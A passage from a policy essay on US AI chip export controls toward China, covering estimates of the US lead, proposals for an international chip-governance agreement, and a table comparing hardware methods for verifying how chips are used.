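Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says that closing the loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Twelve months is plausible, since the present 16-fold advantage in computing gives 13 months without distillation. A 24-month lead is harder to reach because, at 13-fold annual growth, it requires about 170 times as much computing as China has. 80,000 Hours estimates that American production is about 50 times China's, which would give a lead of 18 months if China eventually had only its own chips.

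The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* objects that countries gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model, and that China is ahead in wide use. Its estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models, two to three months, is lower than nearly all others. Wide use also requires chips, which China lacks, but Chinese developers have partly avoided that problem by giving their models away, since foreign users then supply the computing. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026).

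It is also unclear when denial would have achieved enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead the United States needed before it could safely slow down. None gave a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian agrees that chips and memory limit China more than electricity, talent or data do. But if the policy has no target, Beijing has nothing to gain by cooperating.

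### Holding the leverage for an AI agreement

A third group of researchers wants governments to keep control of the chip supply so they can enforce limits on dangerous AI. These researchers don't necessarily think such limits are needed today. Controlling chips works because training a leading model takes many thousands of them, and they are easier to find and count than software or ideas.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Only countries that regulated their largest training runs and accepted international inspection could import advanced chips. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*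 (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) would add a worldwide chip registry, production quotas and chips that stop working above a set amount of computing.

Under Barnett's version, governments would ban training runs above a threshold, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory so that only those sites received them. Each country would also have to let others check that it was complying. People could keep using existing models, so countries would give up less under the agreement.

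Inspectors would need ways to tell what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 possible methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now | They leave out chips that developers own themselves |
| Software that recognises training from power and network use | 95% accurate where operators cooperate | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
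| Measuring a site's electricity use | Usable now for large sites | It cannot tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Counters in the chip that enforce a limit | 18 months to four years of development | No working prototype exists, and a state could tamper with the chip |

Chips with built-in limits would then need another four years to become widespread. Counting from Ansari's paper in April 2026, that means late 2031 at the earliest and possibly 2034. China may have made its first chips with its own EUV machines by then.

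Cheaper training is a more immediate problem. The November rule lets a data centre abroad provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H100s without a licence. If a dangerous model took 10,000 H100s to train today, 757 would be enough to train it in the same time after about two years and four months at Barnett's slowest rate of progress, or less than eight months at the fastest. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limits or also restrict research, which would be far more intrusive. Once somebody has trained such a model, others may need only a few chips to run it.

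Rivalry can use up the leverage too. A country that cannot get advanced chips whatever it does has no reason to accept inspections in return for them. Fist, Khan and colleagues see less conflict between denial and agreement. They argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer American lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more influence in negotiations. That is plausible if Washington is prepared to trade away some of the lead, but Qian's conversations suggest it might not be.

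The two approaches agree about chipmaking machines. Barnett wants governments to keep the supply chain concentrated and to send equipment only to countries likely to accept verification. They differ more about rented chips. Barnett would encourage small buyers to use chips over a network, because that keeps the hardware in a few large data centres that governments can watch. A Chinese company renting in Malaysia gets the computing, but the operator can see how much it uses and cut it off. If the November rule drives that company to Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia, the company will have less computing for a few years, but foreign governments will no longer be able to monitor it.

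For an agreement, the United States would also have to offer something China wants. China's refusal of the H200 suggests that older chips would not be enough, so the United States might have to offer its best ones. It would have to accept the same limits and inspections for American developers, since China could hardly sign a treaty that restrained only Chinese developers.
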